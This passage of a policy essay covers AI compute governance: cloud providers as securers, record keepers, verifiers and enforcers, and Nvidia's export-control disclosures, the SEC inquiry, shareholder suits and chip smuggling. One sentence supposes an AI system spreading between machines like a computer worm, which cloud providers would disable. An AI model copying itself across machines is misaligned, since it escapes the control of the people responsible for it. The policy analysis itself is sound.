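The economic argument is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. If American users could outbid everyone else for Huawei's chips, Huawei's growth would threaten them less. In practice, many would refuse to use those chips for fear that the Chinese state had tampered with them, and BIS has warned that using certain Huawei chips could break US law. Chinese companies have similar fears about American chips. Compute will therefore probably flow less freely than the sceptics assume.

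### What a cloud company can see

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he claimed that "no company alone can stop smuggling." Huang has obvious reasons to say this, but some researchers who favour strict oversight of AI also think a vendor is poorly placed to provide it.

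*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would give the main duties to compute providers, the companies that operate data centres and make their chips available to AI developers. It calls providers a "more precise and adaptable" mechanism than export controls on chips. A provider can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, whereas a vendor makes a single decision, at the sale, that covers whatever the buyer does with the chip for years. Heim is not an opponent of compute governance, and he also helped lead the paper by Sastry and colleagues.

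Providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these they can probably work out what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has consumed. A rough estimate of the compute takes four numbers:

compute used = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A customer might rent 20,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model to the government. Nvidia's invoices would show that somebody had bought the chips, but not whether one developer was using them all to train a single model or a thousand customers were sharing them.

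Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects customers' models, algorithms and training data from theft, and widely used AI services from attack. Large providers already do much of this because their customers demand it, but the law could set a minimum standard, as it does for data centres that hold medical or military data.

As a record keeper, the provider logs who its customers are and how much compute they use. Governments could use these records to track the growth of AI or to find the people responsible after an incident. The provider would often keep the records private until the authorities made a lawful request, though regulators might require automatic reports on very large training runs.

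As a verifier, the provider takes a more active role and checks what customers tell it. It can confirm their identities, as banks do, and can probably distinguish training from inference (the running of a finished model). But it can't yet check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope providers will eventually offer "confidential computing" services that let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their work.

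Lastly, the provider acts as an enforcer by limiting or cutting off compute for customers who break the rules. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable an AI system that was spreading between machines like a computer worm.

The US government began building part of this scheme. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these duties to domestic customers, which would have provided some of the oversight that export licences can't.

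Supporters of pressure on vendors can reply that the scheme depends on honest providers, since a cloud company helping Chinese buyers evade the rules would keep poor records of it. According to WKYU, Huang testified that Nvidia at some point learned that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American regulators have limited power to inspect a data centre in Southeast Asia, but Nvidia can stop selling to its owner.

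A chip vendor can also pass duties on to cloud companies. In late November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. It also said it was implementing the new US remote-access rules worldwide. Pressure on Nvidia may therefore be one of the quicker ways to get foreign providers to do some of the work that Heim and colleagues propose.

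Neither approach deals easily with a company like Google, which designs chips, owns data centres and trains its own models. Heim and colleagues say such a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal, but a provider that verifies its own activities needs an outside check. They also warn that AI developers could move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

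### Power over compute

Other critics worry more about control over compute succeeding than failing. A strict worldwide regime would need intrusive powers, and it would govern a resource on which much of the economy may come to depend. Whoever ran it could use those powers to stay in control permanently. The critics consider this especially likely when democratic institutions are weakening, and some think a permanent tyranny could be worse than human extinction because of the suffering it might cause. They accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but complain that advocates of a slowdown weigh that danger only against what would be lost through delay, and ignore the danger of the regime that would enforce the slowdown.

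Critics dispute the comparison advocates often make between AI chips and uranium, which governments already control. They say that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and the critics know of no technical method that would identify the dangerous ones while keeping nearly all the others private.

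Ball has a similar worry about on-chip governance, which means building in components that track a chip's location or check what it computes. In principle, these could catch people who misuse open-weight models, which developers can't monitor after release. But they would also be a government-mandated security weakness in every advanced chip, and at worst could be used to monitor all AI work. Ball gives the example of American telecoms companies, which are required by law to provide wiretapping access for the police. That access helped Chinese hackers get into their networks. He also expects some users to move to hardware that escapes the controls.

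Ball concludes that compute governance isn't suited to overseeing American developers. He would rather have government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from certain lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

This objection matters more for some measures than for others. A kill switch would let officials stop anyone's work, including a political opponent's, whereas a registry would only let them see who owns large clusters. Even critics who fear a permanent tyranny may accept some export controls and know-your-customer checks. Heim and colleagues aim their scheme at customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which excludes almost everyone.

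Supporters also propose dividing the power, for example by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. This would make it harder for one government to race ahead in secret, but it wouldn't prevent a government from abusing a separate power to turn chips off. Leaving compute unregulated wouldn't spread power widely either, since five American companies already own most of it.

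American practice so far partly supports the critics. BIS can restrict a company's sales by sending it a letter, and the Trump administration set aside the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release. These are small powers compared with a worldwide kill switch, but they suggest officials would want similar discretion over a stronger system.

### A vendor with its own aims

Nvidia has its own plans and a great deal of money to pursue them, but proposals for compute governance often treat it as a supply of chips that governments can turn on or off. The company's lease guarantees and promises to rent capacity already help determine which AI developers and cloud companies can expand.

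Some commentators imagine Nvidia gaining far more power over AI. If developers can copy one another's algorithms within weeks, the main thing that separates them is compute. A company that designs the chips and decides who gets them first could then demand a say in how people use advanced AI, or try to build the most advanced systems itself. Some also suspect that Nvidia has hidden access to the chips it has sold, but they offer no evidence. A more ordinary worry is that a company that wants to please its customers and protect its revenue will be half-hearted about restricting who gets its chips.

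Members of Congress from both parties took this view in December 2026. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

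*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lists things Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and why it had stopped selling to the company. This is weak evidence about what Nvidia knew, since its sales and legal records would be more reliable than its chief executive's memory. It is somewhat better evidence that the matter wasn't a priority for its leadership. Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He has acknowledged an affair from late 2024 to early 2026 with a woman who was an executive at Megaspeed, though he says he gave her no confidential information.

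Supporters can answer that Kraakman's theory already assumes a self-interested gatekeeper, and that Nvidia responded to pressure. The day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer and a senior executive to assess the national security risks of its products and customers, as Business Standard reports, and backed legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis. This fits the prediction that a vendor under serious pressure will do more than the law yet requires. But Nvidia could choose measures that suited it, and the requirement to use Fleet Intelligence falls on foreign neoclouds, which have less bargaining power than its largest customers. Nvidia also still argues in Washington for sales to China.

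Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in 2026, and the board rehired him at President Trump's urging, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Huang told senators he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return. Helping to restore Huang may give Trump influence over Nvidia, but it may also make him reluctant to punish the company.

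Nvidia's independence could matter less as its biggest customers design more of their own chips. The company would then be less dangerously powerful, but also less useful as a gatekeeper. Governments would have to press Google and Amazon as well, or turn to TSMC.

### The disputed questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of tyranny people should accept to reduce the risks from AI. Much of the rest depends on the answers to these questions:

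1. Can securities law make a chip vendor find out, or disclose, where its chips end up?
2. How many chips do smugglers move, and how much can a vendor know about its customers' customers?
3. Can vendors or governments reliably track chips after a sale without creating security weaknesses or driving away foreign buyers?
4. How much compute do restricted companies rent abroad, and can governments stop them through the cloud providers?
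5. How soon can restricted buyers get enough chips from other designers, and do Nvidia's lost sales speed this up?
6. Will governments keep up the pressure when it becomes costly to them or to the companies?

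## What securities law can and cannot make a chip vendor do

No US securities rule requires a chip vendor to find out where its chips end up. The rules mostly require a listed company to describe its business honestly. They could still help someone who wants to put pressure on Nvidia, because they apply to all its sales, including those that need no export licence, and shareholders can enforce some of them without waiting for the government.

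### What a listed vendor must report

Suppose Nvidia's sales staff suspect that a cloud company in Southeast Asia, which buys $500 million of chips a quarter, is passing them on to China. A general warning in the risk section of Nvidia's annual report that customers might divert its products would probably be enough. But if Nvidia knew that diversion had already happened, it would get into trouble for describing it as something that might happen, because courts have treated that kind of warning as misleading.

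Nvidia must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. An effect is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A single customer of this size would hardly meet that standard, but a likely government crackdown on sales to the whole region would.

The duty to report legal proceedings covers significant lawsuits and any proceedings that the company knows a government authority is contemplating. Courts have generally not treated an investigation that might lead to nothing as such a proceeding. In the litigation note of its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), for the year to 25 January 2026, Nvidia described several lawsuits about cryptocurrency mining in detail. It mentioned government inquiries only in general terms and said it expected no material harm from them. Commerce Department investigators had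 asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed eight months before that year ended, according to a December 2026 letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

Accounting rules require a company to break down its revenue by country, with a separate figure for any foreign country that provides a material share. The company chooses how to assign sales to countries but must disclose its method. It must also report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Two unnamed direct customers provided 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Even Megaspeed would probably have stayed below the 10% threshold, since the senators put its purchases at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, about 7% of Nvidia's $174.6 billion in revenue for the five quarters to April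 2025.

A company must file an event report (Form 8-K) within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive. These events don't include suspicions about a customer or new export licence requirements, although a company can choose to report such licence requirements.

The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. The company must maintain controls that bring the necessary information to the people who write the reports, and its outside auditor gives a yearly opinion on the controls over financial reporting. These rules are the closest securities law comes to a duty to know things. Nvidia has to make sure that bad news about its revenue or legal position reaches its top executives, but securities law doesn't require it to send inspectors to Malaysia to look for problems.

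Anything the company tells investors, in filings or through journalists, can fall under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud. A shareholder who sues under the rule must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that investors relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth under this rule but not over pure silence, even if another rule required the company to speak. Nvidia could therefore say nothing about its suspicious customer with little risk of a private fraud suit, but it would need good grounds to tell a newspaper that it had checked the customer and found nothing wrong. The rule discourages vendors from speaking, much as the Prodigy judgment discouraged online services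 from screening content.

### The licence letters of 2022 and 2025

Disclosure works well when a government decision costs the company a lot of money. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* quotes the event report that Nvidia filed five days later, before BIS had published any rule. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022), about 7% of the $5.9 billion in revenue it had forecast for the quarter. AMD said the same evening that it faced new restrictions too.

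Nvidia filed again the next day. It said the government would let it continue developing the H100, which involved sending technology to China, and to support American customers of the A100 until March 2023. The filing did little to calm investors, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), and Nvidia's shares had their steepest intraday fall since March 2020.

Nvidia received the H20 letter in April 2025 and told investors about it six days later, after the government had added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The actual charge was $4.5 billion.

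Without Nvidia's reports, the public might have learned of both letters much later. But the reports focused on the letters' cost to Nvidia, and outsiders learned little from them about who had been buying the chips. By contrast, Nvidia filed no event report for the July 2023 letter, on sales to parts of the Middle East, because it expected no immediate material effect on its results. It mentioned the requirement in its quarterly report at the end of August. The restriction mattered for policy because it extended the controls to a new region, but investors had little money at stake.

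### How Singapore dropped out of the accounts

Until 2025 Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address. Revenue billed to Singapore rose from $6.8 billion in the year to January 2024 to $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. Nvidia's total revenue roughly doubled over the same period. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025) reported that only about $473 million of goods went to Singapore itself.

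When Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue in 2024, many people began to suspect that chips were reaching China through it. The revenue figures helped outsiders decide where to look, but they didn't prove smuggling, since a multinational can have innocent reasons to be billed in Singapore.

Singapore's share reached 22% of revenue, or $10.2 billion, in the quarter to July 2025, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*, which summarises an article in *Fortune*. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, and it recalculated earlier years in the same way. Its annual reports therefore allow a comparison of the two methods for the year to January 2025:

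| Country | By billing address ($ billion) | By headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not shown |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

The new method is more informative in one respect, because it adds $7.9 billion to the Chinese total, presumably from Chinese companies that were buying through addresses elsewhere. BIS also looks at headquarters when it decides whether a buyer needs a licence. Nvidia now also estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

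But the new method is bad at revealing a buyer like Megaspeed. Every customer based outside the United States, Taiwan and China now falls under "Other", which came to $8.7 billion over the two years to January 2026. If the senators' figure is right, Megaspeed alone bought nearly $12 billion of chips in that period. Nvidia must then have counted a good part of those sales under those three countries, most likely because server makers based there bought the chips first.

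Press reports in November 2026 gave Singapore a much larger share. IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) mentions a report, based on company accounts, that Singapore sales had climbed to almost half of Nvidia's global revenue. Business Today attributes roughly half of Nvidia's 2025 sales to its Singapore "unit". The *Financial Times* put the sum at $104 billion, which would be 48% of revenue in the year to January 2026. These figures appear to cover sales by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary to customers anywhere, so they don't contradict the 22% that Nvidia billed to addresses in Singapore.

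Jensen Huang defended the change before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* reports that he said it helped shareholders understand where Nvidia was shipping its chips, rather than where customers had their billing offices. This doesn't fit the new figures, which are based on customers' headquarters, because Nvidia warns that the chips may go elsewhere. Huang also denied that Singapore had ever been 22% of revenue, although Nvidia had reported that share by billing address. He may have meant the share of chips delivered to Singapore, which was tiny.

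Nvidia's motive for the change remains unproven. Investigators requested the Megaspeed records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June and introduced the new breakdown in the autumn. Wyden and Warren think Nvidia may have wanted to hide its ties to Megaspeed from investors. Huang told the committee, "We were not dishonest to our shareholders." Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told *Fortune* that public information isn't enough to tell whether the change had anything to do with export controls.

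The accounting rules let Nvidia choose the method, and Nvidia told investors that it had changed methods. The senators had to ask where the chips went. They requested a list of shipments by product and final country, due 14 December. Huang promised the Banking Committee's chairman an account of Nvidia's sales and shipments to Southeast Asia.

### How many chips make a material sum

Accountants often treat 5% as a rough first test of whether a sum is material. They usually apply it to profit, but applying it to revenue shows the scale. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion:

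5% × $115.8 billion = $5.79 billion

Huang told the broadcaster CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. At the higher price:

$5.79 billion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 145,000 chips

At the lower price, the number is 193,000. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so even 145,000 B200s have the computing power of roughly 330,000 H100s. These numbers are rough because prices vary and Nvidia sells many of its chips as parts of larger systems.

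Matching the computing power of the 20,000 H100s in Sastry and colleagues' example cluster would take only about 8,800 B200s, which would cost around $350 million, or 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. A government might care a lot about a secret cluster of that size in China, but the sale would make almost no difference to Nvidia's accounts. The gap widens as Nvidia grows, because the 5% threshold rises with revenue. In the quarter to April 2025, when revenue was $44.1 billion, the threshold was only $2.2 billion.

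Size isn't the only test, however. SEC staff warned companies in 1999 not to rely on 5% alone, and said that a small misstatement may be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. One reason is that an illegal sale can cost a company far more than the sale was worth, through fines, lost licences or new restrictions. For events that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A simple version is:

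expected effect = probability × size of the effect

Suppose, for illustration, that the $350 million sale was illegal, and that there is a 10% chance its discovery leads to restrictions that cost Nvidia $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, nearly six times the value of the chips.

Even if an illegal sale is important to investors, Nvidia wouldn't necessarily have to disclose it in its filings. Federal courts have often held that a company needn't disclose wrongdoing that no authority has charged, unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

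### The crypto-mining penalty

The SEC has penalised Nvidia once for what it failed to tell investors about its buyers. In 2017 many people were using Nvidia's gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency, a business that could collapse whenever cryptocurrency prices fell. Nvidia reported strong growth in gaming in two quarterly reports, and the SEC found that it had failed to disclose information suggesting that miners were driving much of this growth. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle the case in May 2022, without admitting or denying the findings.

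The SEC's 2022 case against Nvidia is a useful precedent for chip diversion, because it concerned who was buying the chips and whether that demand would last. If Nvidia knew that smuggling accounted for a material part of its growth in Asia, the SEC could make much the same argument. It could do so without proving intent to deceive, because the provisions it used in 2022 require only negligence. But the penalty in that case was only $5.5 million, which Nvidia takes in about every six minutes at its late-2026 rate of sales.

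Private enforcement can be slow. Shareholders sued over the same events in December 2018. A district court dismissed their case in 2021, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal but then dropped it, and the case returned to the district court in February 2025. It was still pending when Nvidia published its 2026 annual report. Nvidia had set aside no money for the case because it considered a loss reasonably possible but not probable.

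### The SEC inquiry and the late quarterly report

In November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was investigating whether Nvidia had misled investors (Raj, 2026, *Why US SEC is probing Nvidia disclosures amid turmoil after Huang's exit*). Reuters then reported that the SEC's enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. The SEC has declined to comment. According to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, and it's unclear whether it concerns the Singapore change.

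An SEC inquiry into Nvidia might have nothing to do with where its chips went. Analysts have also questioned Nvidia's financial support for its customers, which can make it hard to judge how sound Nvidia's revenue is. In October the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining whether AI companies were fully disclosing their risks to investors.

Nvidia usually files its quarterly report on the day it announces its results, but on 17 November it published only the results. It had 40 days from the end of the quarter to file the report, according to Prokerala's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). On the last of those days, 4 December, Nvidia told the SEC that it needed until 9 December. It had filed a quarterly report late only once before, in 2006, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control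 Weaknesses*.

Nvidia attributed the delay in its quarterly report to "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, gaps serious enough that a major accounting error could go unnoticed. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and hadn't reported relationships that company policies required them to disclose. Complaints to Nvidia's internal hotline had also not reached the right people, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no errors in its published accounts, but investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances that the controls worked, or on the similar opinion of its auditor, PwC.

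The board's investigation began with Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive and now also covers possible breaches of export controls. Nvidia is separately re-examining some shipments of controlled products involving Taiwan to determine whether they complied with US export rules and whether they affect its accounts.

This may be the best evidence that securities law can make a vendor check on its chips. Nvidia's top officers have to certify the quarterly report, so they have reason to settle doubts about export compliance before they sign. BIS didn't have to order the review. But it took a scandal about the chief executive to prompt it. The same duties had applied in every earlier quarter, and Nvidia and its auditor had concluded that the controls were sound.

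### The class action and the share price

On 9 November 2026, the day after the board announced its investigation, shareholder Mark Kistenmacher sued Nvidia and Huang in a federal court in California. He wants to represent everyone who bought Nvidia shares between 9 October 2025 and 8 November 2026. Anews (2026) reports that he alleges Nvidia misled investors when it said a review had found no evidence of diverted chips, and when Huang called the company's dealings with Megaspeed "normal". He says both statements were misleading because Nvidia and Huang hadn't disclosed the relationship or the national security concerns around it.

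The claim relies on half-truths, as the *Macquarie* decision requires. Nvidia had no clear duty to discuss Megaspeed in public, but in October 2025 a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and found no sign of diversion. Kistenmacher can win without showing that any chips reached China, but he must show that Nvidia's statements were misleading, that the people responsible knew this or were reckless, and that the truth, once it came out, caused investors' losses.

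That last step could be difficult. Nvidia's shares fell 42%, from $239.24 at the close on 6 October to $138.81 at the close on 4 December. They lost 4.3% on 9 November, 14% on 20 November and 7.8% on 4 December, but more than half of the total fall came before 9 November. The Nasdaq fell by over 4.5% on 20 November, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, and other chip companies' shares also fell sharply on 4 December. Investors were worried about the whole AI industry as well as Nvidia's conduct.

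Still, the market can hurt Nvidia far more than the SEC did in 2022. The fall on 9 November alone removed about $194 billion from the company's value, some 35,000 times the crypto-mining penalty. A chief executive who is paid largely in shares has a strong reason to avoid another such fall. But investors also sold in September 2022, on the news that Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips to China. They punish a vendor for losing sales to export controls as well as for scandals about evading them, so a government that wants fewer sales cannot rely on pressure from investors.

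### Directors and whistleblowers

Nvidia's directors also have duties under the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to hold directors liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for detecting serious legal problems, or if they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings. Directors who tried in good faith and failed are not liable, so shareholders seldom win. They have done better when the problem was central to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no process for overseeing food safety.

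Export compliance is arguably as central to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. Nvidia had no dedicated chief compliance officer in its first 33 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly report, flags top management failures*. That alone wouldn't prove that its directors breached their duties, since Nvidia had compliance staff and says they had looked into Megaspeed. The directors would face more legal risk if they knew federal investigators had asked for records on a major customer and did nothing.

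Steve Schnipper, another shareholder, sued Huang, Colette Kress (the chief financial officer) and current and former directors on 18 November 2026. He brought the suit on Nvidia's behalf, as a derivative suit, so any damages would go to the company. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) lists his claims, including breach of fiduciary duty and misleading statements in Nvidia's filings. He alleges that Nvidia's public account of its visits to Megaspeed conflicts with the account of a Commerce Department official who visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in 2024 and found it "suspicious". Schnipper also asks for reforms to how Nvidia is run. These could be more useful for export control than damages, because a settlement might commit the board to regular reviews of high-risk customers.

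Many of these claims depend on what people inside the company knew, and the SEC pays such people to come forward. Anyone who gives it original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In 2023 it paid one person $279 million. An Nvidia employee could use this program to report a misleading statement about diversion, but not the diversion itself.

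In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to close that gap. It would create a similar scheme at BIS and pay informants a share of the fines. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so if a distributor diverted $100 million of chips and paid the maximum fine, an award at the SEC's rates would be between $20 million and $60 million. Staff at a distributor or a small cloud company could also apply, and they are more likely than Nvidia's staff to know where the servers went. The awards would depend on BIS collecting the fines, which is hard when the offender is a foreign shell company with no assets in the United States.

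### The conflict-minerals rule

Congress could try requiring chip vendors to report where their chips go, whether or not investors care. It used securities law for a foreign-policy purpose in 2010, when it ordered the SEC to write a disclosure rule on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold because trade in these minerals was financing armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

The SEC issued the rule in 2012. A listed company that needs any of these minerals for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into their origin. If it has reason to think they came from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate the supply chain and publish a report. The rule doesn't ban buying the minerals. Nvidia files a report under it every year, so US securities rules require more from the company about the source of the tin in a B200 than about where the chip ends up.

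The SEC expected companies to spend $3–4 billion at the start and another $200–600 million a year. The actual cost was probably lower. Researchers at Tulane University and the compliance firm Assent estimated that the roughly 1,300 companies that filed spent about $710 million in the first year.

Manufacturers challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it. But the court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the government couldn't make companies describe products as not having been found "DRC conflict free". The judges said this forced a company to "confess blood on its hands" and violated its right to free speech. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they wouldn't recommend action against companies that skipped the supply-chain investigation, the most demanding part of the rule.

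The measured effects are discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that about two-thirds of companies couldn't determine the country of origin in the first year, and none could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) compared Congolese territories with and without gold mines before and after the law. They estimated that the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% in territories with an average number of gold mines. In 2024 the office concluded that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo and was associated with more violence around small gold mines. Gold is valuable and easy to smuggle, so armed groups could turn to it as other minerals became harder to sell. Supporters reply that many smelters began to accept audits, and that armed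 groups lost ground at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

Disclosure for social purposes has worked better in mine safety. The same 2010 law made listed mine owners include the safety records of their American mines in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared those mines with mines whose owners weren't listed, and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The owners already had the facts and controlled the mines, so they could respond to embarrassment by making the mines safer.

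A chip vendor falls between the two cases. Nvidia can trace its own products by serial number, which is much easier than tracing tin back through a smelter that mixes ore from many mines. But it no longer controls a chip after the sale, and it could report in good faith that it didn't know where some of its chips were. A rule that required only figures, such as how many of the chips it sold were installed in each country, would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that made Nvidia label its own sales as suspect.

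Publication may be the wrong tool, because smugglers can read SEC filings and detailed figures would reveal Nvidia's customers to its competitors. BIS could get the same facts confidentially, as it will through the monthly reports that its November 2026 rule requires from some suppliers. Congress might do better to copy the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which bans the bribery of foreign officials and also requires listed companies to keep accurate records of their transactions, however small. An equivalent for chips would require a vendor to record the declared owner, location and user of each large shipment, and would make the vendor liable for records its staff falsified.

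### Companies that file nothing

Securities law covers some of the chip supply chain well. AMD, Amazon, Google's parent company, the server maker Super Micro and the neocloud CoreWeave all file the same reports as Nvidia. Anthropic joined them in November 2026 by selling shares to the public. Regulators who want to oversee AI developers could learn from Anthropic's filings how much it has promised to spend on compute, though not necessarily what it does with the chips.

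Some foreign companies with shares in New York, such as TSMC and Alibaba, file annual reports with the SEC but don't have to file the quarterly reports required of American companies. On 23 November 2026 US authorities blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, over the possible diversion of computing equipment. Alibaba disputes the allegations. It would be liable under Rule 10b-5 if it knowingly misled its American investors about the allegations.

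Huawei has no listed shares and doesn't have to file reports with the SEC. The same is true of Megaspeed and most of the small distributors and cloud companies through which a chip might reach a forbidden buyer. Securities law can therefore affect such a company mainly through its listed suppliers, and only as far as those suppliers know what it is doing.

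## Smuggling, and what a vendor can know about its customers' customers

Many export rules apply only to a seller with knowledge, so a vendor usually hasn't broken the law if its buyer deceived it. How much the rules can achieve through Nvidia therefore depends on what Nvidia knows, or could find out, about companies further down the supply chain.

For years Jensen Huang said he had seen no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. His account fits some of the known cases well and others poorly.

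### How chips leave the lawful chain

Most of the prosecutions so far involve an ordinary sale by a server maker or reseller to a company that claims it will use the machines itself. Prosecutors say the company is a front, its paperwork is false, and the machines go on to China, often through other countries.

*Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S. in scheme to export AI* (CBS News) reports that in November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Some of them had allegedly set up a fake property company in Florida. The authorities stopped two further shipments. A month later the Justice Department announced a larger case, over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The owner of a Houston company had already pleaded guilty, and *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* (Savov) reports the charges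 against two other men. The Wire China reports that the owner had bought thousands of chips from the computer maker Lenovo, so Nvidia had no contract with him.

Smuggling pays well because Chinese buyers may offer one and a half to two times the normal price. Selling restricted American chips inside China isn't illegal there, so resellers can advertise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers netted about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS was spending about $55 million a year on export enforcement.

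Sellers' checks do stop some orders. Prosecutors allege that three business partners tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China, and claimed that the users were in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped that order and a later attempt to buy 500 more, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The seller dealing with a suspicious buyer has the best chance of noticing something wrong, and in many cases that seller isn't Nvidia.

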